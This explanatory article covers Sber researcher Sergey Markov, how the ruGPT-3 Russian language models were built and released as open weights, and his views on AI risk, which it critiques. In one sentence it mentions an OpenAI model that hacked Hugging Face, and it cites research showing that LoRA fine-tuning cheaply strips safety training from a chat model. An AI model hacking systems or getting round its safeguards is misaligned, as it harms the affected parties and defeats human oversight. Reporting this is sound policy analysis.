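# Sergey Markov on ruGPT-3, Russian Language Models and Open Release

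## Who Markov is and how ruGPT-3 was built

Sergey Markov is a Russian machine-learning researcher at Sber, the state-controlled bank also known as Sberbank, and writes about artificial intelligence for the general public. He ran one of the departments that worked on ruGPT-3, a family of Russian-language text models that Sber trained and began releasing for free in 2020. Sber modeled them on GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had described earlier that year.

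He came to the field through computer chess. The Chessprogramming wiki lists him, under the spelling Sergei Markoff, as the author of SmarThink, a program that won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004. It also credits him with a 2003 search technique, the Botvinnik-Markoff Extension. A chess program can search a tree of possible moves only to a limited depth, and Markov's rule makes it search deeper along lines where the same threat recurs. He later founded XX2 Vek, a popular-science site whose name plays on "22nd century".

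In late 2021, at the time of Serokell's interview *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* (2021), Markov headed the department of experimental machine learning systems at SberDevices, the Sber company that makes voice assistants and the devices that run them. *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025), published in the Belarusian science magazine Наука и инновации, introduced him as Sberbank's director for AI technology development, in charge of research on models such as the text generator GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky. He used the same job title in a July 2026 column for the Russian business magazine Эксперт, where he also said he had helped make the software that took over part of the work in Sber's call centres.

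### What kind of thing ruGPT-3 is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text from the tokens before it. Given the opening "The capital of France is", the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares that prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make that token slightly more probable. The weights start out random and, after many adjustments, encode what the network has learned about grammar, facts and style. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

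The ruGPT-3 models are base models, which only continue text and had no further training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Sberbank's 2020 announcement, *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, explained that a reply continues a dialogue and an answer continues a question, so a large model can still attempt many tasks if the user first types in a few worked examples. Without examples, the results are less dependable. A base model given only a question may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

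### Markov's part in it

The project began when the bank's management set aside computing time for it. The department of experimental machine learning systems led the work at SberDevices, and a team called AGI NLP led it at Sberbank.AI, the bank's own AI division. SberCloud, which maintained the supercomputer, helped set up the software. Markov headed the SberDevices department in late 2021, according to the Serokell interview, and presumably a year earlier too.

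Markov made one of his few public remarks about ruGPT-3 in that interview. The interviewer asked whether the work on ruGPT-3 had helped with ruDALL-E, Sber's image generator. Markov replied that "quite the same team" had made both, and that the first training code for ruDALL-E came mostly from a branch of the ruGPT-3 code.

Markov also co-wrote the main technical account, *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023), which has thirteen authors. The paper describes thirteen models from the Sber group, including three ruGPT-3 models. The public description of the Large model lists only Dmitry Zmitrovich. Markov was the head of a leading department and a co-author, but none of these documents credits him with a particular design decision, so they don't support calling him the creator of ruGPT-3. The English copy of the 2020 announcement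 is a machine translation without a byline, so its statements are Sberbank's rather than his.

### The text and the tokens

The two departments assembled a first corpus of more than 600 gigabytes. According to Sberbank, it included a large collection of Russian literature, the Russian and English Wikipedias, news sites, question-and-answer sites, the public sections of the Russian forum Pikabu, the archives of a popular-science portal and a banking portal, and an existing research corpus called Omnia Russica. The team added material from GitHub and Stack Overflow to see whether the model could handle program code. The AGI NLP team did much of the cleaning, removed duplicates and prepared the tests. The resulting corpus was about 90% Russian and 10% other languages. OpenAI's had been 93% English and 7% other languages, which is the clearest reason for building a separate Russian model.

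Zmitrovich and colleagues later gave a smaller figure, 450 gigabytes, and a shorter list: Wikipedia in both languages, news, books and a filtered crawl of the web. The list omits code and forum posts. Removing them, or stricter cleaning, could account for the 150-gigabyte difference, but neither source explains it.

Before training, a tokenizer has to split all this text into units. Sber used byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, in this case at 50,000 tokens. Common Russian words and endings become single tokens. A vocabulary built on English text would split the same words into many fragments, since each Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes, and fewer words would fit into the fixed number of tokens a model can process at once. Large could process 2,048. The team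 trained it on passages of 1,024 tokens for most of the run and doubled the length only at the end. This saved computation, because the computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of the passage length.

### Dense and sparse attention

Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, is the core of the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token, the network blends in information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the ones that matter for the prediction. In dense attention, every token can draw on every earlier one, which makes about two million pairs for a passage of 2,048 tokens. Sparse attention computes only some of those pairs, such as near neighbours and a few distant positions, so it takes less computation but may miss relevant information.

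OpenAI had alternated dense and sparse layers in GPT-3 but had not published their exact order, so Sber could not copy the arrangement exactly. It trained Large in two versions on the same data with the same tokenizer, one with alternating layers and one dense throughout. The dense version cost more to train, and Sber judged it the strongest model of the first release. It was also useful as a baseline. Researchers were proposing forms of attention that needed less computation every few months, and measuring how much accuracy each one lost required a fully dense model of the same size.

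The first release contained these two versions of Large and one of Medium. The project's GitHub page, ai-forever's *Russian GPT-3 models*, also includes a Small and an XL model. The first three rows below come from Zmitrovich and colleagues, with scores from the Russian SuperGLUE test suite. The size of XL comes from *ruGPT-3 XL 8k*, a later adaptation by the user evilfreelancer.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training run | Card-days | Russian SuperGLUE (of 100) |
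|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 125 million | 12 | 7 days on 32 cards | 224 | 43.8 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 16 days on 64 cards | 1,024 | 46.8 |
| Large | 760 million | 24 | 16 days on 128 cards | 2,048 | 50.5 |
| XL | 1.3 billion | – | – | – | – |

### Spreading a model over many cards

The cards are Nvidia V100 graphics processors. Sber's supercomputer Christofari, which went into service in 2019 and was then the fastest in Russia, had 1,200 of them, 16 in each of its 75 nodes. The language team shared the machine with groups working on computer vision and speech, and used about a tenth of it for Large.

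Training on many cards usually means giving each one a full copy of the model and a different batch of text, then averaging their corrections. This works only if each card has enough memory to train a full copy. Training takes far more memory than the weights alone, since each card must also store a correction for every weight and the running statistics of the optimizer, the routine that applies the corrections. A common estimate is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12 gigabytes for Large and 21 for XL, not counting intermediate results. Each card has 32 gigabytes.

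Two software packages deal with the problem. Megatron-LM, from Nvidia, cuts the big matrices inside each layer into slices, so that several cards compute one layer together and exchange their partial results. DeepSpeed, from Microsoft, divides the optimizer's statistics among the cards instead of storing them all on every card, as the ordinary method does. Sberbank used both, and credited DeepSpeed with making models above 1.5 billion weights feasible without a lot of extra code. Large needed less, and in its public description, *rugpt3large_based_on_gpt2*, Zmitrovich mentioned only Transformers, a widely used general library. For XL, ai-forever named DeepSpeed and Megatron.

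### How much computation it took

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to produce the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Hence

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For Large and 80 billion tokens:

6 × (7.6 × 10⁸) × (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The figure of 80 billion tokens is very probably the count for one pass over the data. Zmitrovich and colleagues gave it as the total for all of training, but Zmitrovich's own description of Large lists 80 billion tokens "for 3 epochs", meaning three passes, and the model's entry on the Russian benchmark MERA repeats this. Dividing the 450-gigabyte corpus by 80 billion tokens gives 5.6 bytes per token, or just under three Cyrillic letters, which is believable. If 80 billion were the total for three passes,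 each pass would have some 27 billion tokens, and the average token would be more than eight letters long. That is longer than the average word in Russian prose, and a token is usually a word at most. With 80 billion tokens in each of three passes, training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, three times the first answer.

The reported training times differ less than they seem to. Zmitrovich describes about 14 days of training on 128 cards with shorter passages, then a few days on 16 cards with longer ones. The paper reports 16 days on 128 cards, which may combine the two stages.

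The same rule can be used to check the estimates Sberbank gave to explain why it needed a supercomputer. Sberbank estimated that a single V100 would take about half a year to train the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, and almost 500 years to train the largest, with 175 billion. OpenAI trained every size on about 300 billion tokens, so the small model needs 2.25 × 10²⁰ operations, and finishing in half a year requires about 14 trillion operations per second. The large model needs 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and finishing in 500 years requires 20 trillion per second. At the slower speed, it would take 700 years. The difference may arise because bigger matrices keep a card busier, or Sberbank may have rounded loosely; it did not publish its calculation. A single V100 could not actually train the large model, because the weights alone need about ten times the card's memory, so the 500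 years only indicates how much computation is required.

The half-year figure is close to what Sber's own Small model took, which was 224 card-days, or a little over seven months on one card. Sberbank also said Christofari could train such a model in a few hours, but that would require using all 1,200 cards and losing no time to coordinating them. The real run took a week on 32 cards. Even Large was soon a modest project by Sber's standards. In the Serokell interview, Markov said training the ruDALL-E models took 24,256 card-days, about twelve times as many as Large.

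### What the name promises

Zmitrovich reported a final perplexity of 13.6 for Large on held-back test text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 13.6 means that Large was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 13.6 equally likely tokens. Pure guessing over the whole vocabulary would score 50,000. The figure is useful for comparing models that share a tokenizer and a test set, but it cannot rank Large against OpenAI's models, which split different text into different tokens. In its guide, which the GitHub user gguman keeps a copy of as *ruGPT3-(Small, Medium, Large, XL)*, the Sber team recommended XL or an older model called ruGPT2Large instead of Large, because those two were well tested and had the best perplexity.

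The SuperGLUE scores in the table show a similar pattern. The suite has nine tasks in reading, inference and common sense, and people average 81.1. Scores for ruGPT-3 rise slowly with model size, and on one reading task Small and Large both score 21, while people score 93. ruRoBERTa-large, a model from the same paper with a different design and less than half of Large's parameters, scored 68.1 overall. That comparison is unfair to ruGPT-3 because the researchers fine-tuned ruRoBERTa, training it further on examples from each task, but tested the ruGPT-3 models without this extra training. Still, ruGPT-3's score of 50.5 is far from the performance that had made GPT-3 famous.

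Those came from the version with 175 billion parameters. Large had about 1/230 as many, and XL about 1/135. Sber's naming was consistent with OpenAI's, whose list of eight GPT-3 sizes includes a "Large" with 760 million parameters. Here the name "GPT-3" refers to the architecture and does not imply equal ability. The team partly reconstructed that architecture from OpenAI's written description and built on published code for the previous generation, GPT-2, as the file name of the Large model shows.

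Small models are cheap to run, however, and in November 2021 Sber put the 760-million-parameter model into Joy and Athena, two of the three characters of its voice assistant, as the trade site Voicebot reported in *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021). Joy had previously used a GPT-2 model to chat.

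## Why the weights were published and what followed

Few Russian groups had the computers to train a model like ruGPT-3. In its 2020 announcement, Sberbank estimated that training the largest GPT-3 would cost more than a billion roubles at commercial cloud rates. Even ruGPT-3 Large would have taken more than five years to train on a single V100 card. The finished weights are free to download. Sberbank hoped that publishing them would "spur the work of Russian researchers and developers" and that people would build their own products on them. Zmitrovich and colleagues, including Markov, later made a similar argument that open weights let a community speed up its research and develop industrial applications.

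He made a broader case for open source in his interview with Serokell, which was mainly about the image generator ruDALL-E. He said open source is "essential for scientific progress", and not only in deep learning. Researchers reproduce one another's results, test them for bugs and vulnerabilities, fix the errors and introduce better solutions, and he said anyone outside this cycle risks falling behind.

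These statements contain three arguments, and each needs different evidence. The first is that people who cannot train a model can still work with a published one. Supporting it requires examples of outsiders doing something with ruGPT-3 that they could not have done as well with another available model. The second is that outsiders can check the work, which requires cases where someone outside Sber reproduced a result or found a fault. The third is that outsiders' improvements return to Sber, which requires cases where Sber adopted them. The project's GitHub page has 2,091 stars, which take one click each to give, and 439 copies, but this popularity is not enough to establish any of the three arguments.

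Sber released the ruGPT-3 models under the MIT licence, and the ruGPT-3 code and ruDALL-E under Apache 2.0. Both licences are permissive, letting anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights. Neither licence requires companies to publish their changes, so Sber could only hope that they would share improvements.

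### Who used the models

Sber used a contest to seek users for the models. According to Sberbank, it trained the three models of the first release especially for "AI 4 Humanities: ruGPT-3", a contest held as part of its AI Journey conference. Entrants had to submit a prototype built on ruGPT-3 that addressed a business or social problem. A junior track asked for a program that could write essays for the final-year school exams in Russian, literature, history and social studies. The contest gave people without a supercomputer a reason to try the models, but the prototypes are weak evidence of lasting use because they were built for a prize.

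Published research is better evidence, though much of the early work came from people close to the project. In *Using Generative Pretrained Transformer-3 Models for Russian News Clustering and Title Generation*, Tikhonova, Pisarevskaya and colleagues (2021) entered ruGPT-3 in a competition on Russian news. They grouped articles by measuring the model's perplexity on pairs of them, without further training. Roughly, if one article makes another easier to predict, the two probably cover the same story. This gave an F1 score of 0.7, where 1 means finding every true match and no false ones. They also fine-tuned the model to write headlines, and these scored 0.292 on ROUGE and 0.596 on BLEU, two measures of how much wording a generated text shares with a human-written one.

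The clustering method needs the probability of every token, so it would not have worked with a chatbot that returns only finished text. But two of the four authors, Maria Tikhonova and Tatiana Shavrina, also co-wrote the main technical account of ruGPT-3, and a third, Oleg Shliazhko, contributed to its code. They might well have had access to the weights without a public release.

ai-forever lists five papers that mention ruGPT-3. Two have no author in common with the technical account: one by Shatilov and Rey on simplifying sentences, and one by Daryna Dementieva and six colleagues on rewriting abusive messages in neutral language. The list depends on people adding to it and has not grown in years, so it probably misses some outside work.

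The clearest example of what access to the weights allowed came in 2026, when Pavel Rykov, who publishes as evilfreelancer, extended the context of ruGPT-3 XL from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. The original model had a learned vector for each of its 2,048 positions and none for later ones. Rykov filled the new positions by repeating the old vectors in order, which left the model's handling of short texts intact. He then trained the model further on news articles, joining several to make each long example and keeping 40% of the examples short.

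The work took about six and a half hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Sber's original run had taken around ten days on 256 cards, according to ai-forever. Perplexity at the old length rose only slightly, from 11.68 to 11.77, but at 8,192 tokens it was 13.00. More context should normally make the next token easier to predict, so the new model can process long texts but doesn't yet benefit much from them. Still, Zmitrovich and colleagues had named the short context as a limitation and left it to future work, and one person with one card began that work. Demand was small, with the model's page showing 44 downloads in a month.

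### What came back

Markov gave one concrete example of an improvement from outside Sber. He told Serokell that in October 2021 Sber received a pull request, a proposed change to its published code, that made its models generate up to ten times faster. Sber adopted it for both ruDALL-E and ruGPT-3.

One change could help both because ruDALL-E works much like a language model. It splits the user's request into tokens with the tokenizer from ruGPT-3 Small, then continues the sequence with a picture, filling a 32-by-32 grid line by line. Another network turns the grid into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The system repeats this several times with different settings, then a model called ruCLIP selects the image that best fits the request and another network enlarges it. Because each candidate image takes 1,024 generation steps, a tenfold gain in speed matters a great deal.

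This is good evidence for Markov's argument, and it concerns ruGPT-3 directly. However, he did not name the contributor or describe the change, and "up to" ten times is the best case. He implied there had been other such contributions but gave no second example.

The public record of the ruGPT-3 code shows little outside influence. ai-forever received 17 pull requests from 14 accounts and merged six. Only three people are named on the 137 recorded changes, including Shavrina and Shliazhko. The faster generation code may have gone into ruDALL-E's separate repository. By early 2026 nobody had updated the ruGPT-3 code for more than three years, so there was no active project to send improvements to. Rykov published his version on his own page.

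### What outsiders could check

Anyone with the weights can run tests that the developer did not. The benchmark paper *MERA* (2024) evaluated 19 open models with a method that needs their token probabilities, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not provide. One of its tests covered moral judgements about people's actions. For the three ruGPT-3 models, the correlation between their answers and the benchmark's ethical labels ranged from about −7 to 9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. People scored between 67 and 88. The check was useful but not fully independent, since MERA's code is in the same GitHub account as Sber's models.

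Markov told Serokell that a model carries the prejudices of its training data and that ethical tests were standard at Sber. Yet Zmitrovich and colleagues, including Markov, did not test their models for social bias or stereotypes, citing a lack of peer-reviewed Russian test sets. They advised developers to run their own safety evaluations before deployment, which the open weights made possible.

Users opened 98 issues in the ruGPT-3 repository from 68 accounts, and an issue took about two months to close on average. Some were presumably requests for help rather than reports of faults, so the total overstates how much checking users did.

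The training data is harder to inspect. Sber published its training scripts and named its sources, many of them public, but it does not appear to have published the cleaned corpus. Outsiders could gather similar text but could not repeat the training run exactly, although reproducing results was the first item on Markov's list. They also could not search the corpus for test questions or determine its true size.

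### ruGPT-3.5 and its rivals

With its next large release in the series, Sber separated the open model from the product. In April 2023 www1.ru reported that Sber had presented GigaChat, its rival to ChatGPT, in a closed test. The system included ruGPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that Sber promised to publish "in order to accelerate the development of the open-source community". The report gave this as the company's reason and did not attribute it to Markov.

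Sber kept the promise that year. The change history of ai-forever's *ruGPT-3.5-13B* (2023) has entries from May and June. The release contains a tokenizer, settings and six files of weights totalling about 53 gigabytes. That is four bytes per parameter, so Sber published the weights at full precision instead of a compressed copy. prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model* pointed out that the MIT licence allows developers to put the model in commercial products.

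The same article describes two stages of training, the first on 300 gigabytes of books, scientific articles and social media posts and the second on 110 gigabytes that included program code and legal documents. MERA's *ruGPT-3.5* (2024), the developers' entry for the model on the benchmark, reports that the first stage took 45 days on 512 V100 cards, eleven times the card-days of ruGPT-3 Large, and used 300 billion tokens. That token count cannot be right if the dataset held 300 gigabytes of mostly Russian text, because a token would then average one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. At Large's ratio of bytes to tokens, 300 gigabytes would be about 53 billion tokens. The reported figure may come from confusing gigabytes with billions of tokens, but an outsider cannot tell without the corpus.

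The finished chatbot remained a service, so anyone who wanted an open equivalent had to fine-tune ruGPT-3.5 to follow instructions. Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023) did this in *Accessible Russian large language models*. Their case for open access was that companies often cannot send personal or corporate data to someone else's server, and cannot safely build critical systems on a service that may stop working or block them. A model running on a company's own machines avoids both problems.

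Kosenko and colleagues compared ruGPT-3.5 with Meta's LLaMA models and XGLM, a smaller multilingual model. The scores below are for versions fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers used two datasets for fine-tuning. One, Saiga, contained text generated by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms prohibit using such text to train commercial competitors. They assembled the other from permissively licensed English data, mostly by translating it into Russian. On MT-Bench RU, GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. MMLU RU consists of exam questions with four options, so random guessing would score about 25.

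| Base model | Parameters | MT-Bench RU, Saiga | MT-Bench RU, permissive data | MMLU RU, Saiga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 13 billion | 5.04 | 3.64 | 42.60 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 4.19 | 3.51 | 35.91 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 3.65 | 3.20 | 30.18 |
| ruGPT-3.5 | 13 billion | 3.23 | 2.18 | 26.79 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 4.5 billion | 2.35 | 2.18 | 24.91 |

ruGPT-3.5 lost to LLaMA models with about half its parameters, and on the permissive data it only tied with XGLM, which is about a third of its size. By the researchers' count, a mere 26 billion of LLaMA-2's two trillion training tokens were Russian. The Saiga comparison is not quite even, because the LLaMA versions were ready-made and the researchers trained the ruGPT-3.5 version themselves. But they trained all the models on the permissive data, and there the gap between ruGPT-3.5 and the LLaMA models was still at least a full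 point.

GigaChat itself scored 4.03, well above the 3.23 that Kosenko and colleagues got from its published base. Much of that difference presumably came from the fine-tuning that Sber kept private. ChatGPT scored 8.07.

The results from *MERA* were worse. ruGPT-3.5 scored 20.8 out of 100, against 20.5 for random guessing, and the three ruGPT-3 models scored between 19.1 and 20.1. Lack of instruction training does not explain the low scores, since other base models did much better, with LLaMA-2 13B at 36.8 and the French model Mistral 7B at 40.0. On simple arithmetic, ruGPT-3.5 got 2.9% right and Mistral got 95%.

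So by late 2023 a Russian start-up that wanted its own chatbot could do better with LLaMA-2, which also allowed commercial use. The access argument was much stronger in 2020, when the open Russian models, such as RuBERT from the research group DeepPavlov, were mainly for analysing text rather than writing it.

Since then, newer models have far outscored ruGPT-3.5. In late May 2026 it ranked 517th on MERA's first leaderboard, with a score of 0.213 out of 1. MERA's *Human Benchmark* (2023) lists people second, with 0.852. MERA's *GPT-5.4* (2026) lists OpenAI's model sixth, with 0.821, and MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) lists Sber's later model 22nd, with 0.712. In September 2026 MERA (2026) introduced a new set of tests because the best models had reached or passed the human score on several of the old ones.

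### What Sber gained

Sber may have published its models for business reasons, since a free model can bring in customers for paid computing. Markov told Serokell that using the models was free and that companies paid for the minutes of processor time they used on the Christofari supercomputer. He said the same arrangement applied to ruGPT-3.

Sber probably gained in reputation and recruitment too. In the same interview Markov described building a machine-learning team in Russia as "quite an uphill climb" and said Sber wanted to compete on equal terms with Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI. He also called the ruGPT-3 repository its most popular project. He did not say that Sber released models to attract staff, but a well-known open project makes recruiting easier.

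None of this makes the weights less useful to the people who download them. The licences also limit Sber's advantage, since a customer can run the model on another company's cloud. The commercial motive better explains what Sber kept back. A base model needs fine-tuning and hardware before it is much use, so giving it away can create demand for computing time. Giving away a finished chatbot would have undercut GigaChat. This fits what Sber did in 2023, but the company has since gone further. Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* offers the weights of Sber's 2026 flagship assistant, along with the base version and training checkpoints.

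## Markov on the risks of AI and how to regulate it

After Sber released the ruGPT-3 weights under the MIT licence, it had almost no control over who used them or for what. An advocate of open release therefore needs a view on the harm AI can do. Markov explained his view most fully in the December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации, five years after the release. He discussed AI in general and did not mention ruGPT-3.

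### Errors that nobody can appeal

Markov treats popular fears of AI, such as the plot of *The Terminator*, with irony, though he adds that people should not take them lightly. He sees the real dangers in fairly ordinary systems that make decisions about people, sometimes wrongly, and leave the victims no way to object.

His first case was Joy Buolamwini's research at the MIT Media Lab. By his account, face recognition worked worse on dark-skinned people than on light-skinned people, and worse on women than on men, because the training data had too few examples of some groups. If an airport or a payment terminal relied on such a system, a large group of people would face delays and lose access every day. Buolamwini's 2018 study with Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, not programs that identify people. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned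 women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Markov's second case was the British Post Office. Starting in the 1990s, it told people who ran its branches that money was missing and made them cover the shortfall. For years they asked for an audit of the computer system, and the company refused. Some lost their jobs and some went to prison before the courts accepted that the system was at fault. The system was accounting software with no AI in it, but the case fits his argument well because the Post Office treated a computer's output as proof and let nobody check it.

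He also imagined a bank that refuses a loan because someone mistyped the customer's date of birth. The customer cannot inspect the system because it is a trade secret. Markov compared the effect on a person's life to that of a court verdict, except that a court offers open evidence, a lawyer and a hearing for both sides. He wanted transparent algorithms, checks on the data and a way to appeal. Markov works for Russia's largest bank and did not say whether its borrowers can appeal.

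These harms are real, but they don't show that other risks are small, because past disasters include only what past systems were able to cause. Open weights also do little to help the refused borrower, who needs to see the bank's data and its rules for approving loans. Those stay private even if the bank builds on a public model.

### Photoshop and the pencil

The interviewer asked whose morals should guide a model when people disagree about what is good or just. Markov replied that many proposals for regulation rest on a naive understanding of how the technology works. He said that if the makers of Photoshop had been required to prevent every illegal or offensive picture, the program would never have appeared, and people could still draw the same pictures with a pencil or paint them on a fence. At the end of the interview he made a similar point about hammers, which people can use to build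 a house or break a skull.

He had divided responsibility in much the same way in 2021, when he told Serokell that a model is "a piece of technology" to build into products, not a finished product. On that view, whoever builds the product has to deal with any prejudices in the model, though Sber kept some of the responsibility, since he said ethical tests were standard there.

The comparison is a good argument against requiring developers to prevent every misuse, because no maker of a general tool could do that. It is a weaker argument against requiring them to prevent some misuse. Since 2003, Adobe has included software in Photoshop that recognises many banknotes and blocks images of them from being opened, and the product has remained successful. A language model also differs from a pencil because it supplies the skill and can write thousands of messages overnight, whereas a forger with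 a pencil has to know how to draw and makes one picture at a time.

### What happens to the filters

In 2020 Joy, a character in Sber's own assistant, used GPT-2 Medium to make conversation, an earlier and smaller model than ruGPT-3 Large. Sberbank wrote that a chat model of this kind needed some safeguards, and described two. A set of rules gave controlled answers to some of the most sensitive questions, and a separate model gave evasive answers to provocative ones.

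Both measures are outside the language model's weights. Sber runs the whole system, so the assistant's users have to go through them. Someone who downloads ruGPT-3 gets only the language model and can run it with any rules or none. A careful company will add its own filters, but a spammer has no reason to.

The base model can't replace them. MERA's entry for ruGPT-3 Large includes two tests relevant to safety. In one, the model chooses between two answers and should prefer the more honest, helpful or harmless one. In the other, it judges hostile remarks about groups of people, again with two options. Guessing would get about half the answers right on either test.

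| Test | Score of ruGPT-3 Large | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, helpful and harmless answers, overall | 0.478 | 0.5 |
| Harmless answers only | 0.466 | 0.5 |
| Hate speech | 0.543 | 0.5 |

The tests had 58 questions on harmlessness and 265 on hate speech, so none of these scores is clearly different from guessing. The hate-speech results for particular groups are even less informative. The model's score of 0.286 on remarks about migrants, for example, is two right answers out of seven. The tests suggest that ruGPT-3 cannot recognise harmful text reliably enough to act as its own filter, which is unsurprising because nobody had trained it to refuse anything. They don't measure how often it writes something harmful.

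### The case against publishing weights

A company can fix a fault in an online service for everyone the same day. If it releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have made or see what they do with them. It also cannot rely on refusals it trained into the model, because fine-tuning can remove them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to Meta's largest chat model of the time with one graphics card and less than $200.

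Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, weighs the case for and against open models in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). He concedes that safeguards on closed models are imperfect, but compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. A closed model also has an owner who is accountable for it. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, Hugging Face knew whom to ask for compensation. In favor of open models, Artzi argues that they spread power more widely, protect privacy by running on people's own devices and sustain academic research, including his own. He thinks commercial interests drive most of the public argument on both sides.

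OpenAI had faced this choice shortly before Sber did. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of fake news, spam and disinformation. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019), of the research group fast.ai, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The magazine The Gradient published an appeal for release and then a reply. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the Photoshop comparison more than six years before Markov used it.

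OpenAI released smaller versions first and studied how people received them. That November it published the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API, which lets customers' programs send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the reply. OpenAI said it did this partly because it could respond to misuse more easily. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford studies both decisions as experiments in a field where researchers normally share what they build.

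Sber published ruGPT-3 a few months after OpenAI opened its API. The release probably posed little danger, because ruGPT-3 Large had half as many parameters as the full GPT-2, which had been free to download for about a year. But GPT-2 wrote mostly English, so ruGPT-3 did make it easier to mass-produce Russian text. It is unknown how many people used it that way. Nobody can monitor the use of published weights, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that few did.

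Withholding would not have helped for long either. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train from scratch. A delay can still be useful if people spend the time building defences.

Markov did not discuss the misuse of published weights in either interview, and direct comments by him are hard to find elsewhere. He came close to the subject in 2021, when he told Serokell that ruDALL-E could make quite realistic pictures of famous people in films they had never been in, and presented this as progress. He also said he did not know for sure why OpenAI had not made its own image generator, DALL-E, easier to reproduce. He may have addressed misuse in a talk or in his book on AI, *Охота на электроовец* ("The Hunt for Electric Sheep"). The pencil comparison doesn't show what he thinks about publishing weights, because it was about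 what a maker should have to prevent, and a company can oppose such duties and still decide not to publish a particular model.

### Slowing down as a danger

Like many advocates of slowing AI, Markov believes that humanity's power is growing faster than its ability to control it, but he uses this premise to argue against a slowdown. In the 19th century, he said, someone who wanted to destroy humanity could have done little more than blow up all the gunpowder. Nuclear weapons changed that, and biotechnology has added to the danger. He argues that people change slowly, and that culture and institutions can close part of that gap only with better technical means. Of these, AI is the one that extends human intelligence.

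Markov counts AI among the defences against catastrophe. He complained that people talk about AI escaping control and never about the risks of deliberately holding it back. He said that holding it back could be a "collective lobotomy" that left humanity "intellectually disarmed" in a range of catastrophes. He also thinks technical progress can't be halted, and compared the attempt to braking hard at enormous speed.

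Markov is right that delay does harm, because a medicine or vaccine that AI would have found next year comes later, and some people die waiting. But he did not estimate this harm or how much danger a slower pace might avoid, and without both estimates the two cannot be compared. The word "lobotomy" also suggests losing existing abilities, while a slowdown would leave every existing system in place.

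Markov's nuclear example can also be used against his argument, because by his own account it was controls and safety rules, not more nuclear technology, that made a nuclear catastrophe less likely. AI could help an attacker design a pathogen as well as help a defender stop one. His argument needs some reason to think that defenders will gain more than attackers, and that no AI system will itself become the threat. Markov was very confident about the second point.

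### The intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and the result soon outruns human control. Markov called this impossible for "quite objective reasons" and described it as a slightly unscientific kind of fiction. Some of his reasons come from physics. Bremermann's limit and the related Margolus–Levitin theorem cap how fast a physical system can compute, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He also mentioned algorithmic complexity, the number of steps a problem requires however clever the solver is.

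These limits exist, but they are very far away. At room temperature Landauer's minimum is

k × T × ln 2 ≈ (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The V100, the card used to train ruGPT-3, uses about 300 watts to perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is about 800 million times the physical minimum for erasing a bit. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, efficiency could still improve 800,000-fold. Growth must end at some physical limit, but there is no reason in physics to expect that limit to be near human ability. Markov pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, which he took as a sign that engineers will probably overcome today's energy limits.

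His practical reasons are better. Energy supply cannot grow as fast as the computing budgets for training, and digitised text grows more slowly than computing power. He expected the returns from adding data and computers to shrink, but thought other methods, such as synthetic data, would continue progress without any fundamental break.

Whether such bottlenecks prevent an explosion depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose each gain in AI leads to another r times as large. If r is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the first, which is twice the first for r = 0.5 and ten times for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the last until something else limits them. Shortages of energy and data lower r, while better AI researchers raise it.

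Markov gave no estimate of r and no argument that it must stay below 1. Bottlenecks can make an explosion less likely, but he gave too little support for calling it impossible.

### Four ways to regulate

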